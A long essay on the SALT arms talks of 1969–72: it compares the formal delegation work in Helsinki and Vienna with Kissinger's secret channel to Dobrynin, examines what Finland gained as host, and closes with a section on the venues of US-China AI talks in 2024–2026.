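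Dobrynin replied on 23 January that Moscow would quite possibly accept, and in February he confirmed that the Politburo agreed in principle. Then progress stopped. The Soviet leaders were occupied with a party congress, which ended on 9 April, and Dobrynin spent much of the spring in Moscow. The delegations reconvened in Vienna on 15 March, and Smith negotiated there for two months without knowing of the offer.

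The White House had a practical reason for the secrecy, because leaks to the press had already exposed the dispute among American officials over an ABM-only agreement. Kissinger later told Smith that only a highly secretive process could have produced the result. But Nixon also wanted the credit and feared that Rogers and Smith would get it. On 26 February he met Rogers and vaguely mentioned "writing a letter or something", which he later cited as proof that he had consulted his secretary of state.

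### Five hours on a boat

In early May, while Kissinger was still waiting for Dobrynin to answer his latest proposal, Semenov began to describe much the same bargain to Smith. At a dinner on 4 May, Semenov read from a written brief that coupled an ABM agreement with restraint on ICBMs. Two days later, at a Soviet reception, two junior members of his delegation took Garthoff aside and urged the Americans to respond. On 9 May, Semenov talked to Smith for five hours during a boat trip. Smith came away believing he had a new Soviet proposal for an ABM agreement and a simultaneous freeze on offensive missiles, and wanted to go back to Vienna with a formal reply.

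Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on the morning of 11 May and complained that "our channel is not working properly", according to the transcript printed by the Office of the Historian. Smith was reporting terms that were new to him but close to what Kissinger himself had proposed. Kissinger could not tell Smith that Semenov lacked the authority to offer these terms, because he knew this only from Dobrynin. He also warned that Nixon would take it as a personal affront if he made an offer to the Soviet leaders and received the answer through a subordinate.

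Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had made no proposal. He said it was "just a delegation fishing" and that everyone in his government knew Semenov could talk for five hours about anything. During the call, he read from an incoming telegram in which Semenov denied going beyond the old Soviet position.

These denials were too sweeping. Smith had reported in his telegram of 6 May that Semenov was speaking on new instructions when he coupled the two subjects, and Dobrynin admitted that he had received a telegram about it. Dobrynin was also inconsistent about what the Soviet delegation knew, saying at one point that its members knew nothing of the private talks and at another that Semenov had orders not to discuss the matter. Kissinger suspected a deliberate attempt to go around the president. More probably, Soviet leaders had let Semenov mention the coupling in general terms before they had approved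 a text for Kissinger, and Semenov or Smith then added the details.

Whatever the cause, the Americans had made themselves vulnerable to it. Smith could not tell whether the Soviets were making a concession or replying to his own president. The Office of the Historian quotes the State Department SALT volume's editor as writing that the messages between Smith and Kissinger often show "miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding".

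### The announcement of 20 May 1971

Kissinger and Dobrynin finished the text over the next week. On 12 May Dobrynin brought a draft letter from Kosygin that no longer restricted ABM systems to defending the capitals and promised that the two sides would "discuss" a freeze on offensive weapons. Kissinger wanted a stronger verb, such as "work on", so that the Soviets could not finish the ABM agreement first and leave the freeze for later. Dobrynin replied that another referral to Moscow would take two weeks, and suggested an oral note confirming that the two agreements would come together. The next day they argued over where to put the words "this year" in the public statement, and Dobrynin got the order he preferred. He said that in nine years in his post he had never seen his whole government work on each sentence.

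On 19 May, one day before the announcement, Nixon and Kissinger told the officials responsible for the negotiations. After breakfast with Kissinger, Smith wrote in a memorandum, published by the Office of the Historian, that he cared about the product rather than the process and thought the product good. But he found the drafting imprecise and warned that critics would object to an agreement to agree. He added that the freeze would stop Soviet programmes but not the new American Minuteman III missile, which he said would be quite a trick if it worked. Rogers took the news worse, telling the White House chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he did not need to take part in such talks but did need to know about them, and that Nixon and Kissinger had promised to keep him informed.

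At noon the next day Nixon read the joint statement on television. The two governments would concentrate that year on working out an ABM agreement and, "together with concluding" it, would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The statement broke a deadlock of more than a year, but the delegations still had to settle how many ABM sites each country could have, which offensive weapons the freeze would cover and how long it would last.

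The statement also left unclear whether the two agreements had to be negotiated in parallel. Within days the Soviet delegation in Vienna took the position that the freeze could wait until the ABM agreement was complete, after which the leaders could conclude both. Kissinger protested to Dobrynin and told the American ambassador in Bonn to slow down the talks on Berlin. The Soviet reading was opportunistic but consistent with the wording. Smith had pointed out the loose drafting the one time Kissinger showed him the statement, but by then it was too late to change much.

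The secrecy also made it harder for Nixon to get the credit he wanted. Kissinger could not tell reporters about his talks with Dobrynin, so CBS and others concluded that Smith and Semenov had negotiated the deal.

### What the delegations did themselves

The formal meetings in Helsinki and Vienna consisted largely of prepared statements, and the delegates explored possible compromises in smaller groups. Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, told the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training in an interview that Smith had wanted to talk informally with Semenov more often than Semenov would allow. Semenov instead picked two of his staff to meet Garthoff, who usually brought at most one colleague because a whole delegation at lunch would have prevented informal talk.

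This arrangement protected Semenov, who was not a weapons expert and could disown anything his subordinates said. The conversations were therefore useful for testing ideas but unreliable as evidence of Soviet policy, as Smith and Kissinger had found in May 1971. Some of the Pentagon's representatives resented that diplomats did most of the talking. Garthoff reported the conversations to the senior delegates and to Washington, and Smith usually showed those delegates even the messages Kissinger thought only he was reading.

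The delegates also had time to get to know each other gradually. A junior Soviet participant told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's senior delegate, had told him his life story during outings in Finland between meetings.

The delegations completed two agreements in 1971. The first required each government to notify the other immediately of an accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon, and the second provided for adding satellite circuits to the hot line. The Americans had wanted to hold both back for a final SALT package, while the Soviets wanted to sign them separately. In late May Kissinger suggested that Semenov come to the United States to sign the hot line agreement and that the accidents agreement wait for a summit.

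Near the end of the summer session in Helsinki, Smith (1971) sent Kissinger *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, which contained paragraphs for the communiqué. The State Department's announcement closely resembled them, and the White House released it on 24 September, the last day of the session. Rogers and Gromyko signed both agreements in Washington six days later. The agreements were modest, but they were the first that SALT produced, and the delegations had negotiated them in the host cities.

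### Submarine missiles and the secret trip to Moscow

Submarines were the main problem left unresolved in May 1971. Nixon wanted the freeze to include submarine-launched missiles, because the Soviet Union was building them quickly and could otherwise continue. The Soviets wanted to freeze only ICBMs. According to the Office of the Historian, Kissinger and Dobrynin discussed the "submarine business" in a telephone call in autumn 1971, when they also set 12 October as the date for announcing the Moscow summit.

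The last Helsinki session opened on 28 March 1972, and a remark by Nixon at a press conference soon caused a misunderstanding. On 31 March Sonnenfeldt (1972), in *Smith's Backchannel re President's Press Conference and SLBMs (Tab B)*, asked Kissinger to tell Smith urgently that the Soviets had misinterpreted it. Early in the session, a Soviet general said that a freeze on ICBMs would be "sufficient", whereas his delegation had previously called the inclusion of submarines inappropriate. Smith asked Semenov privately whether the change in wording was significant. Semenov waited until his interpreter had left the room, then told Smith in Russian that he had "very good antennae".

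Smith guessed a concession was coming, but he saw no sign of one when he dined with Semenov on 10 April. With Kissinger's authority, Smith assured Semenov that the White House did not intend to hold back part of the agreement for the summit. Semenov said his government had no such intention either.

Later that month Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow, mainly to discuss Vietnam, where the North had launched a major offensive. Brezhnev gave him a new proposal on submarine missiles that set a precise ceiling for the Soviet force and required the Soviets to dismantle old ICBMs as they built up to it. On 24 April Kissinger told Nixon that what they had achieved on SALT was "100 percent due to the private channel" (*Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, 1972). He wrote that Semenov had returned to Helsinki from consultations with only two vague hints,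 and that Smith had never given the Soviets a formula for calculating the numbers.

Kissinger had a good case on submarines, where the ceiling and the exchange of old launchers for new ones came through him, but a weaker one on ABM systems. In the same message he conceded that the Soviet proposal resembled what Smith had discussed with Semenov. On 8 April Smith had asked permission to sound out a compromise under which each country could defend its capital and one field of ICBMs. He raised it with Semenov on 22 April and found him strongly interested. The 1972 treaty is based on that compromise. Smith reported that Semenov also offered wording at that meeting on large radars and on a ban on ABM missiles with several warheads. Smith gave no sign of knowing that Kissinger was in Moscow at the time. Haig forwarded the report to Kissinger there in *Message From the President’s Deputy Assistant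 for National Security Affairs (Haig)*.

Kissinger was determined to stop Smith from announcing the breakthrough first. He wrote to his deputy, Alexander Haig, that he had insisted on stopping all further discussion in Helsinki, so firmly that Gromyko left the meeting to telephone Semenov. He said the White House should then call Smith home and show him the Soviet offers, which would "keep him from claiming credit for himself". Kissinger had also arranged for some issue to remain open so that Nixon and Brezhnev could settle it at the summit, although two weeks earlier he had authorised Smith to promise the opposite. He admitted that the Soviets had had great difficulty understanding what he wanted.

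Haig apparently raised the possibility of saving the whole package for the summit. Kissinger answered that the governments would then have to call off the Helsinki talks and that newspapers would report the collapse of SALT. Even he needed the official negotiations to be visibly under way. He also expected a hundred issues to arise once Smith went back.

### The last weeks in Helsinki

Nixon met Smith and the other senior officials in the Cabinet Room before issuing new instructions, according to the Office of the Historian's *Kissinger’s Secret Trip to Moscow and Aftermath, April 19–May 17, 1972*. The delegations then had to turn the bargain reached in Moscow into treaty language before Nixon arrived there on 22 May.

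Messages between the capitals continued to overtake the negotiators' work. On 17 May Kissinger (1972) sent Smith the text of two instructions that the Soviet delegation had just received, which Dobrynin had handed over in Washington. Two days later Kissinger (1972) passed on a Soviet complaint that the American delegation was too slow, and asked for a final agreement by 24 May. On 21 May, while resting with Nixon in Salzburg, Kissinger ordered Smith to reject the Soviet claim to have 48 modern submarines in service or under construction (Kissinger, 1972, *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). He wrote that the real number was 41 to 43, and that accepting 48 would let the Soviets add boats without retiring old ones.

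The next day Smith sent him a list of seven unresolved subjects. Two concerned definitions. The delegations agreed on when a submarine launcher was "operational", for example, but not on when it was "under construction". A third concerned the size of missile silos, and a fourth the distance between a country's capital and its second ABM site. These were small questions for a summit, but each affected how many weapons a country could have or where it could put them.

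Smith also had to explain to Kissinger why the Americans had proposed the figure of 740 for Soviet submarine launchers. The Soviets could have up to 950, but each new launcher above 740 would have to replace an old one. The Americans estimated that the Soviets had between 708 and 752 submarine launchers in service or under construction, and 209 old ICBM launchers available to trade in. Subtracting 209 from 950 gives 741, which the Americans rounded to 740. A Soviet force that started at 740 could reach the ceiling only by giving up practically all its old ICBMs. The protocol that Nixon and Brezhnev signed included the figure of 740.

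In Moscow the leaders worked from the Helsinki texts. Early in the summit Brezhnev told Nixon that he had read the latest formula on silos only half an hour before their previous meeting. He said the experts in Helsinki were "very literate and competent people" who knew the finer points better than he did. In the record published by the Office of the Historian, he then objected to the word "replacement", and Kissinger told him that the two sides had agreed on it in January 1971. The leaders discussed letting silos and missiles grow by no more than 10 or 15 per cent. The signed documents limited only the silos, and the United States stated its view of heavy missiles separately, an outcome Smith had listed as possible. Nixon and Brezhnev also agreed that the second Soviet ABM site should be 1,500 kilometres from Moscow, but the final text required only 1,300.

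The last dispute concerned about 20 old Soviet diesel submarines with three short-range missiles each. On the night of 25 May Kissinger telephoned Smith for advice. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, replied that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in to Moscow exchanges" to be categorical. He advised holding firm, but suggested that if necessary the Americans could leave the boats out of the freeze, provided the Soviets put no modern missiles on them. His message left Helsinki at 11.55 p.m. Moscow time. According to the Nixon Library's *May 25, 1972*, the day's final negotiating session ran from 11.30 p.m. to 12.32 a.m., so Kissinger could not have seen the advice before the session began.

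Smith then had second thoughts and cabled that the concession would give the Soviets a "free ride". Kissinger replied sharply that the 60 missiles made up less than 3 per cent of the Soviet force and that the boats had to surface to fire them. Kissinger had the stronger case on the military facts, but he was asking Smith, who was not in the room, to judge within minutes a bargain whose earlier stages Smith had not seen. In his memoirs, Kissinger conceded that Smith had reason to regard the negotiation as his own.

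Kissinger had told Smith to plan on reaching Moscow on 25 May with Nitze and General Royal Allison, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the drafting kept them in Helsinki a day longer. On 26 May Smith was sending cables from Helsinki before seven in the morning, and Kissinger sent him another urgent message at noon, Helsinki time, according to the Nixon Library's *May 26, 1972*. Helsinki's nearness to Moscow was convenient, since the delegations did not fly there until that afternoon. Late in the evening Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, the Interim Agreement and its protocol in the Kremlin, in front of television cameras.

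Afterwards Kissinger and Gromyko drafted a communiqué on the summit. Gromyko suggested describing the agreements as "reached in Moscow". Kissinger hesitated because of how the delegations might feel, and they settled on "concluded in Moscow", according to the Office of the Historian.

### Stage or workshop

On one reading, Helsinki and Vienna were a stage for decisions that the governments took elsewhere. Kissinger encouraged this view. In a later account, Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, called the private channel the principal venue for relations between the two countries from 1971 onwards. On the other reading, the agreements could not have been written without the work done in the host cities. Both fit part of the record:

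| Subject | In Helsinki and Vienna | In Washington and Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling the ABM agreement with a freeze | Semenov raised it with Smith in May 1971 | Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed on it between January and May 1971 |
| Accidents and hot line | The delegations negotiated both agreements | The governments chose the time of signing |
| Number and type of ABM sites | Smith tried out the compromise | Brezhnev proposed a similar one to Kissinger |
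| ABM radars and warheads | The delegations exchanged texts | The governments approved instructions |
| Submarine missiles | The delegations worked on definitions and replacement rules | Brezhnev and Kissinger settled the main terms |
| Size of silos | The delegations drafted the formula | Nixon and Brezhnev discussed the percentage |

The decisions to couple the ABM treaty with a freeze and to include submarines did most to make an agreement possible, and both came from the capitals, which supports the first reading. That reading does not hold for ABM systems, the subject of the only permanent treaty, because Smith helped find the central compromise and the delegations wrote most of the rules.

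The secret talks also gave the delegations work that better-informed negotiators might have avoided. A summit study held by the Reagan Library describes the results in Moscow as "substantial achievement marred by considerable confusion". Secrecy probably helped Nixon commit to the coupling before its opponents could organise, but keeping Smith uninformed in April 1972 had no clear benefit for him apart from the credit.

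The second reading is right about the drafting, but it is better evidence for the importance of the delegations than for that of the cities. Experts could have defined a submarine launcher in Geneva or Moscow. During the summit, Brezhnev offered either to send instructions to Helsinki or to bring the negotiators to the Kremlin. Nixon preferred to leave them in Helsinki so that he and Brezhnev could move on to other business.

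## What Finland supplied and what it gained

Experts could have drafted the SALT agreements almost anywhere, so a neutral host had to contribute something besides a place to work. Washington and Moscow, Smith's first choice, are a useful comparison because the two governments already had offices, secure communications and police there. Finland's help was not essential where those capitals would have served equally well.

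### Acceptable to both governments

In April 1968, a year before Rogers named Helsinki, the two superpowers asked Finland to lead the countries sponsoring their joint draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the United Nations. In *Finland*, a history of the country's part in that treaty, Juntunen regards the request as a reward for years of patient attendance as an observer at the disarmament talks in Geneva. Finland's cautious disarmament policy, which the diplomat Ralph Enckell had formulated in the 1950s, also suited the role, because Finland backed only proposals that both superpowers were likely to support. This record helps explain why Smith's complaints about Helsinki concerned the winter, Leningrad and Soviet agents, not the Finnish government.

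Austria was also acceptable to both sides, so the talks did not depend on Finland in particular. It is less clear whether they needed neutral ground at all. Rogers and Gromyko signed the first SALT agreements in Washington in 1971, and Kissinger and Nixon both negotiated in Moscow in 1972. Those visits were short, though, and a delegation that spent months in the other side's capital would have been more exposed to political crises. American troops entered Cambodia two weeks after the Vienna session opened in April 1970. Semenov's delegation could remain in Austria during the uproar, but if it had been in Washington, Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether its continued presence looked like approval.

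The same problem arose in May 1972, when Nixon had North Vietnam's harbours mined two weeks before he was due in Moscow. Soviet leaders received him anyway. By then an agreement was almost ready to sign, whereas in 1970 they would have lost little by walking out. Neutral ground was therefore probably most useful in the first year of the talks.

### Equality and the press

Finland treated the delegations alike, but Smith and Semenov arranged the equality that mattered in the negotiations. They alternated the meetings between the two embassies, so even in Helsinki each delegation met on the other side's premises half the time, much as it would have under Smith's plan.

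In Helsinki and Vienna, both delegations were away from their governments. If the talks had alternated between Washington and Moscow, the American negotiators could have walked over to the White House for new instructions during the Washington sessions while the Soviets waited for telegrams. The Soviets would have had the same advantage in Moscow. This would have evened out over two sessions, but a delegation facing a hard decision might have stalled until its turn at home.

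Finland's press centre kept reporters busy, but it was the negotiators' own secrecy rule that prevented them from learning about the talks. The rule also applied in Vienna, where there is no record of a comparable press centre, so the talks evidently did not need one. Distance from Washington was probably more useful. The known leaks came mainly from the American side, and a delegation working in Washington would have lived among the officials, members of Congress and journalists who passed such information on.

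### Restraint, and the absence of mediation

Finland is not known to have mediated on the substance of SALT. There is no known Finnish proposal on the number of ABM sites or the definition of a strategic weapon, and no sign that Smith and Semenov used Finnish officials to carry messages. The closest Finland came to mediating was a remark Karjalainen made to Rogers in September 1969. Asked about Soviet intentions, he said that Soviet leaders "probably" did want to limit arms, partly for economic reasons, according to the Office of the Historian. The Americans may have found this useful, since Finnish ministers saw Soviet leaders often, but it was an opinion about Soviet motives, given two months before the talks began.

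Finnish diplomats were capable of more than hosting. In May 1968 Jakobson, who chaired the sponsors of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, helped settle the last small changes to two of its articles, mostly to meet demands from Sweden and Mexico. Juntunen describes him as more of a persuader than a neutral mediator, because his task was to win other countries over to a text the superpowers had already agreed on. SALT had no need for that role, since there were no other countries to win over. On the main disputes, such as whether to count American aircraft based in Europe, almost any Finnish proposal would have favoured one superpower, and Enckell's policy ruled that out.

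Kekkonen had not always been so careful. Ekedahl (1972), in *"Finlandization" in Action*, a study for the CIA, says that Kekkonen criticised a NATO plan for a jointly controlled nuclear force in early 1965. Ekedahl thought Soviet leaders had probably urged him to do so when he visited Moscow. A similar speech about American aircraft, given while Smith was in Helsinki, would have given Smith a strong reason not to return.

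During SALT, Kekkonen kept to a narrower role. Replying to Nixon's welcome at the White House in July 1970, he said that Finland took no sides in great-power controversies and had no wish to "offer advice to others on how to conduct their affairs" (*Remarks of Welcome to President Urho Kekkonen of the Republic of Finland*, 1970).

No leak from a Finnish official is known either, though the Finns probably had little to leak. Kissinger seems to have taken some eavesdropping for granted. Rentola's *Suomi liu'ussa*, a Finnish article on Soviet policy in these years, quotes a joke Kissinger made to the Finns once the two governments had settled on Helsinki. He said he was sure they would bug the American rooms only for their own use and not for the Soviet Union.

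The talks depended more on Finland's restraint than on anything else it did as host. A host that pushed its own proposals or passed on what it heard would have driven one delegation away. The Austrians showed the same restraint. But this gave Helsinki and Vienna no advantage over Washington and Moscow, where the negotiators would have had no third government to worry about.

### A public sign

By opening the talks in Helsinki, the two governments showed that they were prepared to negotiate in public view only 15 months after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Finland provided the setting, and Austria did the same five months later.

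A ceremony in a neutral capital was a weaker sign than a Soviet delegation arriving in Washington would have been, but it committed both sides to less and so was easier to agree on in 1969. If the Soviets had come to Washington, American officials would have had to explain to their allies why they were welcoming them so soon after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Soviet leaders would have had to explain to theirs why they had sent a delegation there during the Vietnam War.

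Publicity also made the talks harder to abandon, as Kissinger recognised in April 1972. The neutral hosts made it easier to begin in public, but they added little to that difficulty, because newspapers would have reported a collapse just as readily if the talks had been in Washington.

### Recognition as the prize

Kekkonen wanted both superpowers to accept Finland as a neutral country. Möttölä describes how Finland used good offices, mediation and senior posts in international organisations to build up political capital, which it could use in difficult situations, particularly with the Soviet Union. SALT was a good opportunity to do this because the talks brought to Helsinki the two governments whose recognition mattered most. Finland also ran little risk, since it had agreed to host only if both governments wanted it to.

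Juntunen argues that Finnish neutrality was most credible when the superpowers were talking and their relations were predictable, because the 1948 Treaty tied Finland's position to the state of those relations. By that reasoning, Finland gained from SALT even when the delegations met in Vienna.

But the rough nuclear equality on which the talks rested also worried Finnish officers. Rentola writes that some Soviet military thinkers expected such equality to make conventional forces more usable. If neither superpower dared to fire its long-range missiles, the Soviet army would count for more in Europe. On 20 October 1969, the day Dobrynin proposed Helsinki to Nixon, a secret Finnish General Staff memorandum warned that a limited, rapid use of force below the nuclear threshold might become possible. The Soviet Union was the country that could use such force against Finland, and Kekkonen wrote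 "Cf. Czechoslovakia" in the memorandum's margin.

American recognition came easily and mostly before the talks. In August 1969 Nixon told a Finnish ambassador in Bucharest that the Finns were strong people whom he respected. The following month Rogers called Finland a neutral in the best sense. Rentola connects this warmth with American anger at Sweden, whose government loudly opposed the Vietnam War while Finland's stayed quiet. Hosting SALT gave the Americans another reason to praise Finland.

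The first SALT session did not bring Finland the Soviet recognition of its neutrality that it lacked. Ekedahl reports that in late 1969 the Soviet news agency Novosti attacked Jakobson's book for arguing that only Finland could initiate consultations under the 1948 Treaty. In November, the month the talks opened, Kekkonen conceded in a speech that either country could propose consultations if both agreed there was a threat. That month a Soviet press attaché in Helsinki told an American diplomat that the treaty made Finland's neutrality different from that of other countries.

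American praise may even have made matters worse. Rentola describes Soviet officials as applying a lesson from the German socialist August Bebel, that when the bourgeois praises you, you should check your position. Gaining more recognition from either the West or the East could therefore make it harder for Finland to get recognition from the other.

The session also failed to win Jakobson the post of UN secretary-general, because the Soviet Union opposed him. According to Ekedahl, a KGB official said in May 1971 that Jakobson was "totally America's man". The post went to Austria's Waldheim.

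### Moscow and Washington in one week

While the SALT delegations were in Vienna, Kekkonen visited the Soviet Union from 17 to 20 July 1970 and the White House on 23 July.

In Moscow he agreed to extend the 1948 Treaty, due to expire in 1975, for another 20 years. A CIA report of 21 July, published as the State Department's *Intelligence Information Cable* (1970), describes two Soviet concessions in return. Soviet leaders accepted the Finns' emphasis on the word "neutrality" in describing Finnish foreign policy. They also accepted that Finland would seek its own trade arrangements, which Finnish officials understood as unwritten consent to a deal with the EEC.

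Trade was the harder point. Kekkonen ordered Risto Hyvärinen, head of the Foreign Ministry's political department, not to give way on it, then left for a side trip to Kiev. Shortly after noon on the last day, the Finns still seemed as though they might refuse to sign the joint communiqué. Kekkonen privately called the trip his greatest victory in his dealings with the Soviets.

Kekkonen had less reason to celebrate the treaty itself. In Ekedahl's account, the Finns wanted to delete the clause that named Germany as a potential enemy and to make their neutrality clearer. The Soviets rejected this and proposed a new preamble that barely mentioned neutrality and stressed the two countries' special relationship. Kekkonen called the preamble offensive and said he would sign if they insisted, but would then have to resign and explain why. Both sides withdrew their drafts and renewed the treaty unchanged,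 which Ekedahl thought was probably what the Soviets had wanted all along.

The concession on "neutrality" did not last either. In April 1971 Kosygin said that Finland was not neutral on questions of war and peace. That same year, the Soviet side insisted on the communiqué wording that reduced Finnish neutrality to an aspiration. The Soviet Union did not fully recognize Finland's neutrality until 1989, when, as Möttölä recounts, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called Finland a neutral Nordic country during a visit to Helsinki.

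Neither the CIA cable nor Ekedahl's account of the treaty negotiations links the concession to SALT. According to the cable, Brezhnev had raised the extension with Kekkonen in February, and Finnish officials concluded that the Soviets were extraordinarily anxious to secure it before their negotiations with West Germany in August. The officials remembered that the Soviet Union had returned the Porkkala naval base when Finland renewed the treaty in 1955, so they asked for as much as they could. The Soviet wish for a quick extension would have been a much stronger motive for the concession than gratitude for five weeks of hospitality.

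SALT could still have helped Finland indirectly. In a foreword to Ekedahl's study, a senior CIA analyst suggested that Finland could assert its independence chiefly because Soviet leaders did not want to undercut their "peace offensive" in Europe. Bullying the country that had just hosted SALT would not have suited that campaign. The link to SALT is an inference from the general climate of 1970, and there is no evidence of a bargain.

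Nixon made the clearest public link between Finland's hosting of the talks and recognition of its neutrality. He told Kekkonen that he respected Finland's policy of neutrality because it was a neutrality that took part in international organisations. He then thanked the Finns "in this connection" for hosting the "historic conference" on strategic arms. This was an easy courtesy for Nixon, but the Finns made use of it. In August 1972, after an American ambassador used the word "Finlandization" on West German radio, a Finnish official complained to the US embassy in Helsinki. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State*, the official cited Nixon's statements of 1970 as evidence that the United States understood Finnish neutrality.

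### Helsinki as the site of the security conference

Kekkonen also used his visit to Washington to promote the European security conference. Halmesvirta writes that Kekkonen had prepared two arguments to overcome Nixon's suspicions: the smaller countries of Eastern Europe had a strong interest in expressing their national identity, and the conference might therefore put Soviet relations with them at risk. Nixon was interested, but Kissinger kept his reservations.

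Kekkonen avoided this kind of advocacy in SALT. He had good reasons to treat the conference differently, since Finland would have a seat there and wanted things from it. Gaens (2026), in *Looking back to the Helsinki Final Act*, argues that the initiative was a way to ease Soviet pressure on Finnish neutrality and put off Soviet demands that Finland recognise East Germany. Rentola adds that Kekkonen was quietly trying to move Finland's relationship with the Soviet Union into a wider European setting. He could do so only as part of a plan that offered Soviet leaders general acceptance of the post-war borders, which they badly wanted.

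SALT helped this plan by making Helsinki a more credible site. Once the Americans had negotiated there on their most secret weapons, Western governments had a harder time arguing that the city was unsuitable for a conference on European security. Halmesvirta's remark about "moral support" is most convincing in this sense. But SALT was not decisive, since Rogers had already accepted Helsinki for the conference in September 1969.

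Finland's claim to host the European security conference was still vulnerable after four SALT sessions in Helsinki. In July 1972 Finland renewed its efforts to establish relations with both German states. Ekedahl reports that West German officials warned that Helsinki's role in the preparatory talks would be "very much in doubt" if Finland went ahead. The ambassadors still met there in November. SALT did not win Kissinger's support for the conference either. According to Gaens, he said in 1974 that the participants could write their document in Swahili for all he cared.

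Finland probably succeeded mainly because of its work on the conference itself. It had sponsored the idea since May 1969, and Austria, the obvious alternative, had declined to host a similar meeting between 1966 and 1968. Helsinki had also recently hosted both superpowers for SALT without embarrassing either.

### Was Finland neutral enough?

American officials had serious doubts about Finland's neutrality. Ekedahl described a virtual Soviet veto over which parties could join Finnish governments. Voters moved clearly to the right in the March 1970 election, but the Soviets let it be known that they would dislike any change in the coalition, and the Finns formed a new one from the same parties. In August 1972, ten weeks after the last SALT session, the US embassy in Helsinki told Washington that Finland was "not truly neutral" and was in many ways subject to Soviet influence. The embassy considered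 "Finlandization" the right word, although its staff avoided using it locally, according to the State Department.

These judgements are more candid than Rogers's compliment to Karjalainen. Rogers was speaking to a guest, and he coupled the compliment with a complaint about Sweden. The embassy was irritated too, particularly by Kekkonen's recent criticism of the Vietnam War, but it agreed with the CIA study completed the same month that Finland really did depend on Soviet goodwill.

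Doubts about Finland's neutrality mattered less for a host than they would have for a mediator. If the two governments had asked Finland to draft compromises or judge complaints about violations, the Americans would have had good reason to object. As host, it could have favoured the Soviets mainly by helping them spy. Smith's fear of Soviet agents had some basis, but the legible parts of the American papers on the November 1969 incident contain no accusation that Finnish officials helped such agents, and his precautions did not rely on Finnish cooperation. American officials who doubted Finland's neutrality could still accept Helsinki, and they sent their delegation back there three times.

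## Where the United States and China hold AI talks, and whether the venue should rotate

The United States and China opened their official talks on AI in Geneva, a neutral city, in May 2024. When the talks resumed in 2026, they were held in the two countries themselves, mostly during meetings between their presidents or trade negotiations between their economic officials.

### From Geneva to Washington

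President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to the Geneva talks at a summit in California in November 2023. Working-level officials met for one day, 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. No second session under Biden is known. Six months after the Geneva meeting, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The Geneva meeting may have helped bring about that agreement, but AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, gives only the order of events.

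President Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed afterwards that the two governments would set up talks. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. He wanted them to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors". In late July, AsiaOne reported, officials had still not settled the dates, agenda, participants or location, and the Chinese authorities expected to spend another month deciding which ministries to send. Nothing suggests that the choice of location caused the delay.

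Bessent and Chinese officials finally discussed AI on Sunday 20 September. Economic officials talked about creating a channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. The ministry said it took place in the United States during the eighth round of trade consultations, but did not name the city. *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, puts the talks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. A blog is a weak source, but Bessent was in New York for the UN General Assembly two days later, so the claim is probably right.

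After Xi arrived in Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government calls the forum the China–U.S. AI Dialogue.

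| Date | Place | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Working-level officials | No joint statement |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to hold talks between governments |
| 20 September 2026 | United States, probably New York | Bessent and Chinese economic officials | Discussion of an alert channel |
| Late September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | A dialogue and an incident channel |
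| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, in Bessent's account |

### The exchange due by November

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had promised the next exchange by November 2026. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people on the Chinese negotiating side who said that time had been very short at the September talks and that the two governments would take up specific problems in November. The article lists two practical tasks: agreeing on what counts as a major risk, and settling which incidents a government has to report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. A third aim was to give more countries a voice in the discussion.

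The governments said little about when and where the talks would take place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, the Chinese financial news item *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from 华尔街见闻 reported. Later that month the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the presidents' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

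On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the two countries had held conversations "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him as calling the matter a work in progress. He did not say whether these conversations were the September talks or later ones. A week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

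Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for better communication on AI safety but mentions no separate AI session. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November.

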